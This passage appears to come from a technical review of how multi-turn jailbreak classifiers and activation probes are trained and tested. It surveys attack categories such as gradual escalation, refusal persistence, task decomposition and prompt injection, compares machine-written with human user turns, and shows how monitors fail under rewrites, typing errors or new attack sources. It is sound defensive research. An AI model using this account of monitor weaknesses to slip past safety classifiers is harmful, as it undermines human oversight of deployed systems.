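The malicious and benign halves of HarmAmp, the benchmark used to test TrajSafe, are less closely matched. Its 432 malicious scenarios come from HarmBench and Hex-Phi, another collection of harmful requests, and its 446 benign ones come from OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look sensitive. The plans are similar in length, averaging 4.2 steps for malicious scenarios and 3.8 for benign ones. But the pipeline rewrote 56% of the malicious scenarios to suit longer conversations and only 11% of the benign ones. If rewriting leaves a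 recognisable style, a classifier could use that style to predict the label.

Attacks that hide one harmful turn in an otherwise harmless conversation make it easy to build matched pairs. The builder can keep the original conversation as the harmless example, so the two versions differ only from the inserted turn onwards. Both versions must go in the same split, either training or test.

Harmless dialogues can match harmful ones too closely if the label describes intent. A student and an attacker may ask exactly the same questions, and no classifier can separate two identical texts. A classifier trained on such pairs does learn to give them an uncertain score, which is correct. The dataset still needs ordinary chat, because most real traffic looks like it and because thresholds chosen on machine-written harmless dialogues may not suit real conversations.

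### Hu and colleagues' training set

Hu and colleagues combined ordinary chat with hard negatives in a set of 98,626 conversations. Of these, 50,287 are harmless and 48,339 are attacks in eight categories:

| Category | Dialogues | Share of attacks | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing and disguise | 24,392 | 50.5% | The user gives a harmful request a legitimate-looking purpose |
| Escalating manipulation | 9,839 | 20.4% | Short dialogues that start harmful and become more specific |
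| Gradual escalation | 4,986 | 10.3% | A harmless topic turns harmful over 6 to 34 turns |
| Refusal persistence | 4,657 | 9.6% | The user rephrases a refused request until the assistant complies |
| Task decomposition | 2,095 | 4.3% | The user splits the goal into innocent-looking questions |
| Prompt injection and others | 1,214 | 2.5% | Mostly attempts to override the assistant's instructions |
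| Sudden insertion | 903 | 1.9% | One harmful turn appears late in a harmless conversation |
| Context narrowing | 253 | 0.5% | The last user turn asks for a harmful version of a harmless discussion |

Only about a tenth of the attacks are in the category that starts with a harmless topic and moves gradually towards harm. A classifier could miss all of these and still catch nearly 90% of the attacks. The refusal-persistence dialogues do supply the refusals and repeated attempts that many closed-loop generators discard.

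The ordinary chat comes from WildChat, ShareGPT, OASST2 and UltraChat. People took part in the conversations in the first three, while language models wrote UltraChat. Including UltraChat prevents the classifier from treating every machine-written user as an attacker.

The hard negatives are harmless dialogues that share particular features with the attacks. Some become steadily more complex, as a gradual escalation does, and others are very long. A third group contains polite follow-ups, because a user who thanks the assistant and asks for more can resemble one who has just persuaded it to reverse a refusal. Hu and colleagues do not say how many hard negatives the training set contains, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much these dialogues contribute.

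The largest attack category seems to have no harmless counterpart. In about half of the attacks, the user claims a purpose such as journalism or scholarship, or presents the request as fiction. Hu and colleagues describe hard negatives that copy the structure of attacks, but they do not mention any in which a real journalist, historian or novelist explains why they are asking. Without such examples, the classifier could learn to treat the explanation as a sign of an attack.

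Hu and colleagues also use more than one definition of an attack. In the training set, an attack must contain a harmful assistant reply. Elsewhere, they say they follow each dataset's own definition, which may include unsuccessful attempts. Many of the attacks in the test set appear not to meet the training rule. Its 802 Red Queen dialogues have five to seven messages, which is consistent with scripts that stop at the last user turn, and the scripted replies before that turn are harmless. The 469 context-narrowing dialogues also seem to end with the user's harmful request. These two groups make up 22% of the test attacks, and for them a positive label means that the user tried to get a harmful reply, or that the next reply might be harmful.

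### A classifier that reads turns separately

Hu and colleagues' classifier works at two levels. A language encoder with 278 million parameters reads each turn separately, with a marker for the speaker, and produces one summary vector for the turn and one vector for each token. A smaller network then processes the sequence of summaries, using self-attention to compare the turns and cross-attention to look up individual tokens in any turn. The final layer outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

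Reading the turns separately saves a great deal of computation. Self-attention compares every token with every other token, so its cost grows with the square of the length. The classifier accepts up to 24 turns of 256 tokens each, which makes 6,144 tokens. The number of comparisons per layer is:

- 6,144² = 37.7 million, if the encoder reads the whole conversation at once
- 24 × 256² = 1.6 million, if it reads the turns one at a time

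The second level adds comparatively little, because it works with only 24 summaries and one extra vector for the conversation as a whole.

The classifier receives only the first 256 tokens of each turn and, in long conversations, only the last 24 turns. A label can therefore depend on harmful text that is missing from the classifier's input because it comes late in a long reply or early in a 60-turn conversation.

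On the test set of 8,182 harmless conversations and 5,856 attacks, the classifier did considerably better than the other systems:

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical classifier | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.939 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.869 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 0.768 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 88.5% | 0.514 | 3.4% |

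Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both depend on the share of attacks in the test set, which is 42%. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3% and an F1 of about 0.06. The comparison also favours the classifier because, unlike the general-purpose models, it was trained on nearly 100,000 examples labelled by the same team.

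Hu and colleagues tested a simpler version of the classifier that replaces the second level with a plain average of the turn summaries, so it cannot use the order of the turns. It reached an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full classifier. Most of the attacks in this test set can therefore be distinguished from most of the harmless conversations by what the turns contain, regardless of their order. The full classifier's advantage was clearer at the chosen threshold, where its recall was 92% and the simpler version's was 76%.

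Hu and colleagues also examined which turns influence the full classifier. It gave much more weight to later user turns in attacks than in harmless conversations, which they interpret as evidence that it learned to detect escalation. Conversation length may explain part of this difference. They compared 500 attacks with 500 harmless conversations of at least four turns each, and do not describe matching them for length. If the attacks were longer on average, later positions would receive more weight in attacks for that reason alone.

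### Whether the test is out-of-distribution

Hu and colleagues call their test out-of-distribution, meaning that the test data differs in kind from the training data. Their main safeguard is the set of five rules that remove test conversations containing exact overlaps with the training set. They explain that such overlaps arise when synthetic generators draw on shared pools of starting material. A new conversation from the same generator still passes all five rules, even if it matches thousands of training examples in style, length and type of goal.

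The training and test sets clearly share sources for their harmless conversations. UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2 supply 6,665 of the 8,182 harmless test conversations (81%) and also supply training data. Another 1,246 are generated hard negatives, whose types mostly resemble those in the training set.

The attacks are harder to assess because Hu and colleagues do not name the sources of their training attacks. Of the 5,856 test attacks, 3,211 (55%) are generated dialogues. These use gradual escalation, sudden insertion, context narrowing and prompt injection, which are all training categories too. The other 2,645 come from seven external datasets, including Red Queen. Some or all of these may be new to the classifier, but Hu and colleagues do not show that any are.

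The mix of attacks differs between the training and test sets. Sudden insertion accounts for 2% of the training attacks and 12% of the test attacks, and context narrowing for 0.5% and 8%. The test therefore measures whether the classifier can handle a different mix of attack types, which is useful to know, but it does not test the classifier on dialogues from a held-out generator.

The totals limit how bad the results for new sources could be. The classifier missed about 465 attacks, and even if all of them came from the external datasets, it would have caught 82% of the attacks in those datasets. The limit is looser for harmless conversations. If all of the roughly 231 false alarms were on the 1,246 generated hard negatives, the false-positive rate on those would be 18.5%, compared with 2.8% overall. The paper reports the number of conversations from each source but not the number of errors,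 so the actual rates can't be calculated.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* provides a clearer example of a test on new material. The paper names HarmBench and Hex-Phi as training sources and takes its new test scenarios from AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. A different model also wrote the plans. With the paper's monitor, TrajSafe, the share of conversations with a harmful reply fell from 73% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 38% to 8% for Qwen3 4B. However, the test included no harmless conversations from a new source, so a monitor that intervened in every conversation could have done just as well.

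## How machine-written user turns differ from human ones

A classifier trained on machine-written attacks and ordinary chat logs may learn to detect machine-written user turns instead of harm. Several studies have measured large differences between how language models and people write as users, but these studies mostly concern ordinary users with harmless tasks, not attackers.

### Three comparisons with ordinary users

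*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is an early large comparison of machine-written and human user turns. The researchers gave language models the user's first message and the chatbot's reply from each of 2,000 English WildChat conversations. The models had to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would have stopped. Nine open models and 46 usable prompts produced 828,000 simulated messages, which the researchers compared with the real users' messages on 21 measures, including length, spelling, sentence structure and politeness. They also had 12 people try to write the user's next message.

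For measures such as length, Ivey and colleagues calculated the correlation between the simulated and the real messages, which is high if the model writes long messages where the real user did. The correlations were low for both the models and the 12 people, because nobody can reliably guess what a stranger will type next. The models did about as well as the people on vocabulary, meaning and overall style, but worse on sentence structure. They were also clearly worse on one element of style, the use of capital letters, where the correlation with the real users was 0.55 for the people and only 0.18 for the best model.

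In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and simulated users behaved in complete conversations about planning a trip, choosing recipes, buying a gift or learning a skill. The 146 people held 2,124 conversations, and GPT models playing 85 invented users held 1,856. GPT-4o labelled most of the behaviours, and its labels matched a manual check of a sample at least 89% of the time. The people talked to assistants from several developers and the simulated users only to GPT models, but the main differences remained when the researchers looked separately at the people who had talked to GPT models.

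The most recent of the three is *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* by Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026). They selected about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, another public collection, in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. Three general-purpose models each played a generic "human user" and a user with a persona written for the task. The seventh simulator was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. The words per turn below are the average words per conversation divided by the average number of turns:

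| Author of the user's turns | User turns | Words per conversation | Words per turn | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 21 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 12 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 7.0 | 418 | 60 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, task persona | 6.3 | 524 | 83 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.0 | 659 | 131 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 300 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.3 | 309 | 72 | 2.0 |
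| Gemma 3, task persona | 5.2 | 412 | 79 | 2.0 |

UserLM's turns are short partly because the software rejected any message under 3 or over 25 words. The WildChat conversations came from the non-toxic part of the collection, so this comparison excludes many of the users a harm classifier is meant to detect.

### Long, correct and similar messages

Length is the most consistent difference. In the planning tasks, simulated users wrote 178 tokens per turn, while people wrote 37. In Liu and colleagues' data, the general-purpose models wrote 2 to 14 times as many words per conversation as the real users. Giving a model a more detailed persona made it even wordier.

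The evidence that machine-written turns are also uniform in length is less direct. Ivey and colleagues observe that the linguistic features of the simulated messages, including length, varied relatively little between conversations. None of their nine models had a correlation above 0.11 for length, compared with 0.17 for the human annotators.

Correct spelling and grammar used to be a similarly clear sign of machine authorship. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 still make far fewer errors than people, but GPT-5.2 with the generic persona has almost the same average error rate as the real users. It does not reproduce their range from careful to careless typists, however. Liu and colleagues measured how far the error counts would have to shift, on average, to match the real users' distribution, and found a distance of 4.0 for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 for UserLM. The counts come from a rule-based grammar checker,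 which can flag unusual names or technical terms as errors.

Most of the simulated users also wrote messages that were easier to read. The real users' messages had a reading grade of 11.4 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, where a higher grade means harder text, while five of the six general-purpose simulators scored between 6.4 and 9.3. Punctuation may explain part of this gap, because the scale depends on sentence length and a person who leaves out full stops produces very long sentences.

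*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) attributes the tidiness of machine-written user turns to training. Developers train chatbots to give complete, well-organised answers without ambiguity or grammatical errors, and chatbots keep writing this way when they play the user. The researchers told GPT-4o to spread its request over several turns, keep its messages short and make occasional typing errors, but its opening messages still shared more words with one another than real users' did. On a measure of how much vocabulary differs between openings, GPT-4o scored 74% and real users 94%.

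This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that general-purpose models used a richer vocabulary than people, with scores of 112 to 153 compared with 59. But their measure reflects how soon a text begins to repeat its words. A model can use many different words within one conversation and much the same words in the next. A reader would not see this repetition in a single dialogue, but a classifier trained on thousands of dialogues could detect it.

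### Politeness, approval and personal details

The largest differences that Wang and colleagues found concern how users treat the assistant. The figures are shares of conversations:

| User's behaviour | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Negative or mixed feedback | 0.05% | 3.3% |
| Promise to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
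| Formal language | 77.9% | 49.8% |

Most people were neutral in tone and gave no feedback at all. With equal numbers of simulated and human conversations, a rule that attributes every polite conversation to a machine would be right about 98% of the time:

(0.998 + 0.953) / 2 ≈ 0.98

Only one of the 1,856 simulated conversations (0.05%) contained criticism, compared with about 70 of the 2,124 human ones. A person who dislikes an answer may complain, ask again or give up, and training data without such reactions shows little of how dissatisfied users behave.

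Newer models behave more like real users but still differ from them. Liu and colleagues compared how often real and simulated users gave each kind of feedback, including praise, complaints and requests to try again. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 100 (no overlap), GPT-4o mini scored 45, GPT-5.2 scored about 27 and UserLM scored 7.

Customer service shows a similar pattern. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play airline and retail customers in the same 165 tasks. For each behaviour, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

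score = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

Identical rates score 100. A simulator would score 50 if it used polite words three times as often as people do. On communication style, which also covers wordiness and punctuation, different groups of people scored 87 when compared with one another, while the 16 simulators in the main results scored between 22 and 61.

The gap was smaller for reactions to the assistant's mistakes, with GPT-5.1 scoring 88 and humans 94. Zhou, Sun and colleagues still report that simulated customers tend to change course quietly, whereas people push back. The results also don't support a simple rule for choosing a model. Naous and colleagues found that better assistants made worse simulated users, but outside the GPT series, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a model's general ability and how closely it resembled people.

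Simulated users also disclose more about themselves. In the conversations Liu and colleagues studied, they often mentioned relationships, past activities and future plans, and they expressed joy more often than real users did. Task-specific personas made the disclosures of all three general-purpose models less like those of real users. An attacker model with a persona may likewise give a detailed life story when a person would just ask for what they want.

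### Progress and endings

People tended to work through the planning tasks step by step, whereas simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. People's questions also depended a little more on what came before, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1 for simulated users. In the gift task, 55% of simulated users looked over a range of options without exploring any in depth, compared with 6% of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly found that simulated customers gave most of their information at the beginning.

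An escalation generator instructs its attacker to hold back the real request. This stops the attacker from saying everything at once, but the attacker may instead follow a regular schedule that hardly responds to the replies, as in the simulated counselling that Gong and colleagues studied. The expected artifact is therefore steady progress towards the goal, with few digressions and few pauses after a disappointing reply.

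The evidence about how users end conversations is contradictory. Ivey and colleagues found that models simulating users continued the conversation in 87% to 99% of cases, although many real users had left after the first reply. The models' F1 scores for predicting an ending ranged from 0.02 to 0.21, compared with 0.60 for human annotators. Changing the prompt did not necessarily help. The prompt that best reproduced people's wording asked for brief, casual messages without thanks, but it scored 0.02 on endings.

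Wang and colleagues found the reverse, with simulated conversations averaging 3.8 turns and human ones 4.4. After every reply, their software prompted the simulated user to choose whether to stop. Liu and colleagues did not let simulators stop before turn 4 and ended any conversation that reached turn 10. Gemma 3 with the generic persona averaged 4.3 turns, so it usually stopped almost as soon as it could.

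How long a simulated conversation runs depends heavily on how the software handles stopping. In an attack pipeline, the conversation usually ends when it meets the judge's cut-off or reaches the turn limit, so an attack that a person would abandon after one refusal will probably continue unless the builder allows for stopping early.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real and simulated users for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. But the gap is not inevitable, since human judges did little better than chance at identifying conversations from *TRACER*, a simulator that Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained on real customer-service dialogues.

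### From ordinary users to attackers

No published study appears to directly compare the wording of human-written and machine-written attack dialogues. Comparisons of attack datasets usually report the number of turns, the success rate or a general diversity score. Applying the findings about ordinary users to attackers is therefore an inference.

The nearest evidence comes from Ivey and colleagues' second experiment, which used 100,000 WildChat conversations to find out when simulation works well. They sorted the users' first messages into 50 topics and labelled six of these as jailbreaks. For all six, the simulated next message resembled the real one less than it did for the reference topic, research and social science, with coefficients from −0.07 to −0.39. The programming topics all had negative coefficients too, over almost the same range, so the poor results may have more to do with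 unusual text than with harmful intent. The models were also only continuing a conversation and had no harmful goal or attack tactic to follow.

The same analysis found that models simulated people better when the person's first message was polite and had few typing errors, which is how the models themselves write. An attacker model probably also writes longer and more correct messages than many of the people it is meant to represent.

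Some of the other differences may shrink or reverse. Most jailbreaks in WildChat are pasted prompts, which can be much longer than a typical message. The human attacks in MHJ come from university-educated native speakers, who may make fewer mistakes than the average chatbot user. People attacking a chatbot may also be polite on purpose. A builder who finds that polite users are overrepresented among the attacks should check human attacks for the same pattern before removing the politeness.

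Such a check would not be difficult, because MHJ has enough human prompts to compare with those in a generated dataset on length, errors, politeness and openings. Both sets should cover the same harmful behaviours, since topic affects vocabulary and length. The results would describe only one group of professional attackers, but they would still be more relevant than results from conversations about holiday planning.

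### Style, plan and filter

Artifacts in a generated dialogue can come from the attacker model's writing style, the template or plan it follows, or the filter applied afterwards. Comparisons with ordinary users show that style and plan have separate effects. On the same tasks with the same generic persona, Gemma 3 had an error rate of 2.0 and GPT-5.2 had one of 9.9, a difference that comes from the model. Changing the plan by giving GPT-5.2 a more detailed persona for the same tasks increased its output from 659 to 2,102 words per conversation. In the experiments of Ivey and colleagues, the prompt mattered more than the model, as the correlation for message length ranged from 0.08 to 0.11 across models and from 0.02 to 0.21 across prompts.

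User turns generated from rigid templates show especially clear signs of machine authorship. *OpenRT* (2026) gives Crescendo a prompt-diversity score of 0.77, while three methods that apply fixed transformations score below 0.11.

Less is known about filters. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks on the same behaviour became 37% to 39% less varied in meaning as the attackers were trained over 12 rounds. The drop was smaller after matching for length, and without a comparison group, the experiment could not establish the cause.

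The table gives one artifact to expect from each source in each generator family. The entries follow from how the pipelines work and, apart from the fixed text in Red Queen, are mostly predictions:

| Generator family | Attacker's style | Template or plan | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | Long, correct messages that approve of the last reply | Each request goes slightly further than the one before | No refusals, and an ending at the first harmful reply |
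| Actor networks | Well-formed questions that read like an encyclopaedia's headings | An opening about a person, book or organisation linked to the goal | In SafeMTData, a refusal inserted at the first harmful reply |
| Concealed intent | One model's phrasing on both sides of every script | Another person's harmful plan in the first turn, and a standard closing request | In the defence data, equal numbers of successes for every script and category |
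| Role-play | Detailed statements about the user's life and purpose | An opening that already suits the intended label | Few ambiguous dialogues, because the grader removes them |

A builder can trace an artifact to its source by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. Running the same plans with a second attacker model shows which features come from the first model's style, and running the same attacker with new plans shows which come from the plans. The builder can check the filter's effects without a new run by comparing the dialogues it kept with those it removed, if both were saved. These comparisons are only approximate in a closed loop, where changing the attacker's wording also changes the target's replies and therefore the rest of the conversation.

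Knowing the source of a difference matters because fixing one source rarely fixes the others. Adding typing errors to the Red Queen scripts would make the user seem less like a machine, but every conversation would still end with nearly the same request. Asking Crescendo's attacker to write casually would not restore the refusals that the pipeline deleted.

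## Testing whether a classifier relies on style instead of harm

A classifier that relies on shortcuts can still score well on dialogues from the same sources as its training data. Builders can check for shortcuts with five tests, which range in effort from counting words and turns to training the classifier several times.

Most published results for these tests come from single prompts, and shortcuts could have a larger or smaller effect in dialogues. A dialogue has more features that could reveal its source, such as its number of turns and the way it ends, but it also contains more evidence of harm.

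### Length and turn count

For the first test, the builder trains a simple classifier only on measures of length, such as the number of user turns, the total number of words and the average length of a user turn. If this baseline's AUROC is close to the real classifier's, the real classifier could be using length as a shortcut, and its score is poor evidence that it detects harm.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, report an extreme case. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models and trained classifiers to predict which ones had succeeded. The classifiers used the path each conversation took through a space in which texts with similar wording or meaning lie close together, rather than the text itself. The AUROC was 0.991, almost entirely because attacks stopped once they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit.

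Removing the turn count from the classifiers' input left the AUROC at 0.991, because the total length of the path grows with every turn and so supplied the same information. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that had at least six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They recommend reporting results with and without equalizing conversation length, and treating the gap as a measure of how much a classifier relies on length.

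However, equalising the lengths left only 2,926 conversations and reduced the share of successful attacks from 70% to 22%, because most successes had ended before the sixth turn. The lower AUROC therefore comes from an unusual group of slow successes. The conversations were also labelled by attack success, not harm, so the experiment does not show how well length separates attacks from harmless dialogues. The same problem would arise if a judge's cut-off ended every attack and the harmless dialogues came from ordinary chat logs.

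A strong length baseline does not prove that the real classifier uses length, since the classifier may have learned to detect harm. If human attacks also take more turns than ordinary chats, a long conversation is some evidence of an attack, though weak.

### Word frequencies

The next baseline uses the words but ignores their order. The usual method is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives each word in a dialogue a weight:

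weight = c · ln(N / n)

Here c is the number of times the word appears in the dialogue, N is the number of dialogues in the dataset, and n is the number of dialogues that contain the word. In a dataset of 10,000 dialogues, a word that appears three times in one dialogue and occurs in 100 dialogues has a weight of 3 · ln(100) ≈ 13.8 in that dialogue. If it occurs in 5,000 dialogues instead, its weight is about 2.1. A simple classifier then learns which words predict each label.

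If this baseline does about as well as the real classifier, a classifier can score well on the test data without understanding the conversation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this comparison to activation probes. Only the margin by which a probe outscores the strongest text baseline counts as evidence that the probe has found information inside the model. The paper's baselines also include features such as text length, word count and the number of commas.

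A probe on a model's activations can be only slightly better than a word-frequency baseline. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the two at detecting replies that flatter or agree with the user. For Gemma 3 12B, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one dataset and 0.97 on another, and the probe was only 0.01 to 0.03 better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline reached 0.84 and 0.88, and the probe was 0.03 to 0.08 better. The larger gap shows that the probe used information that word counts miss. It doesn't show that the activations contain information that is not in the text, as the paper suggests, because the model computes its activations from the text.

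The baseline needs as much training data as the real classifier, or the comparison will be unfair. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-frequency baseline for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but only 0.836 with 500. Word frequencies were less useful for detecting sentiment, where the baseline scored 0.83 and a method based on activations scored 0.97. A phrase such as "not bad" means the opposite of what its individual words suggest.

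A word-frequency baseline can score well even if the real classifier does more than count words. The useful words may also be real signs of harm rather than artifacts, because harmful conversations have some vocabulary of their own. Testing on new sources can help show whether the words are artifacts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* combines prompts from nine public jailbreak datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same mixture, the best word-frequency classifier scored within one F1 point of a fine-tuned language model. When the classifiers were trained on four of the datasets and tested on the other five, no word-frequency classifier reached an F1 of 0.43. They confidently labelled 72% of the new attacks harmless, so most of the useful vocabulary was specific to the training datasets.

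Builders can also use the baseline to clean generated data. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate examples of conversations that could have serious consequences. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations and then write varied messages for each one. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

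Their best probe, trained only on this synthetic data, had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development portions of outside datasets, most of them written by people. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o also labelled the outside data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases in the test portions.

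### Predicting the generator

A third test measures how easily a classifier can identify which generator produced a dialogue. The builder trains a classifier to predict the generator's name instead of the harm label. High accuracy is a warning sign if some generators supply mostly attacks and others mostly harmless dialogues.

Suppose generator A supplies 400 attacks and 100 harmless dialogues, and generator B supplies 500 harmless dialogues. A classifier that identifies the generator perfectly but cannot detect harm can label everything from A as an attack and everything from B as harmless. It will label 900 of the 1,000 dialogues correctly. If each generator supplied as many attacks as harmless dialogues, identifying the generator would give an accuracy of only 50%.

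Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include jailbreaks, direct harmful requests, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material a model processes, such as emails. A simple classifier using activations from Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified which dataset a sample came from 89.1% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

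Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the classifier instead used features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, with only a few active at once and each ideally corresponding to one concept. After Fomin merged two very similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right.

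The generator classifier can be highly accurate even if the sources share a style, because their subjects may differ as plainly as office emails and password-extraction attempts do. To isolate style, a builder should run every generator on the same goals and test the generator classifier on goals it has not seen. If it still recognises the generators, they must differ in how they write or structure a dialogue. Even then, its accuracy does not show that the harm classifier uses the same information.

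### Rewriting the dialogues

The first three tests examine the data, but rewriting tests the harm classifier itself. If the classifier detects harm, its score should hardly change when someone rewrites an attack in a different style but keeps the meaning, and it should fall when a rewrite keeps the style but replaces the harmful content with harmless content. If the score instead changes with the style and stays high after the harmful content is gone, the classifier is relying on style.

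Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested activation probes on rewritten single prompts. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful terms in the harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same, so the correct label for every rewritten prompt is "harmless". In the paper's example, a question about making a bomb becomes a question about making bread.

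In a further step, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions so that they no longer had the same form as the original prompts. The table shows the probes' accuracy with HarmBench as the source of harmful prompts:

| Model that the probe reads | Original test data | Harm removed, form kept | Harm removed, form changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
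| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Removing the harm lowered the probes' accuracy by 63 to 91 percentage points across four harmful datasets and two harmless ones. The probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites because the rewrites looked like the harmful training prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that probes learn instruction patterns (the typical form and phrasing of a request) instead of harm.

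They also argue that probes rely on trigger words. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a computer process. A basic classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original data, not far below the probes. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94% to 98%.

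These results are strong evidence that the tested probes used shortcuts, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that the problem is inherent to probing. Wang, Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with three types of classifier, but they trained all three on data in which the form of a request predicted its label. McKenzie and colleagues got better results on outside data, which suggests that the choice of training data matters. The models themselves could also recognise harm, as they classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

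A probe could also achieve high accuracy on the paraphrased prompts by labelling anything unfamiliar as harmless. Probes trained on two other harmful datasets behaved much like this, catching between 0% and 43% of the attacks in HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench, but correctly passing 79% to 95% of harmless prompts from a new source. A paraphrase that kept the harm would be more informative, because labelling unfamiliar text as harmless would then be a mistake.

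Small edits can matter as well. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added ordinary typing errors to prompts, changing about three characters in each. Their probe used only the activation at the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Clean prompts | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |

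The probe missed far more attacks even though its AUROC hardly changed, so a rewriting test should also report results at the threshold the builder intends to use. A typing error strongly changes the activation at the affected token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. An error near the end of a message can therefore disturb a probe that uses only the last token. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a point.

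Probes had more trouble with errors spread throughout the message. Those that gave more weight to the most relevant tokens lost about 4 points, while one that averaged over all tokens lost 17. A probe trained only on tidy machine-written text may therefore perform worse on human attacks for reasons unrelated to their content.

David and colleagues also tested two remedies for the last-token probe. Training it on prompts with typing errors reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activation there reduced it to 0.6. The effect of the errors can fade over the added text before the probe reads the activation, and the model can discard the text before answering.

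A rewriting test can show that a classifier depends on a feature only if the rewrite changes that feature, and the rewriting model may add its own style. Removing harm word by word can also produce sentences that ordinary users would not write. A builder should therefore use the same model to rewrite both attacks and harmless dialogues, and have people check a sample for changes in meaning.

Dialogues also take more work to rewrite than single prompts, because the assistant's existing replies may not fit the rewritten user turns. For a text classifier, the builder can edit the user turns lightly and keep the replies unchanged. For an activation probe, the monitored model must process the whole edited dialogue again.

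### Holding out a generator

The held-out-generator test takes the most compute of the five tests and most closely resembles deployment, where attacks will not come from the generators in the training set. The builder trains the classifier without one generator's dialogues, tests it on those dialogues, and repeats this for every other generator, so eight generators require eight training runs.

Fomin applied this method to datasets and compared it with ordinary cross-validation, which divides all the samples into five random parts and uses each part once for testing. In cross-validation, prompts from the same dataset appear in both training and testing. The table gives the AUROC of a simple activation probe for each model:

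| Model | Cross-validation | Each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which means the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. A drop like this is a sign that the classifier had learned something specific to its training sources.

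Accuracy varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one dataset, accuracy was 97.9% when the training data included other samples from it and 96.7% when the whole dataset was held out. On another, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests. It also detected 98.9% of a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none. An average over known generators is therefore a poor predictor of how well a classifier will perform on a new one.

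Some of the drop in the combined AUROC may come from differences in score scale. The combined AUROC pools scores from separately trained classifiers, and the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Two classifiers could each rank their own test data well and still produce many wrongly ranked pairs when their scores are pooled. Builders should report results for each held-out generator separately, including the result at a fixed threshold.

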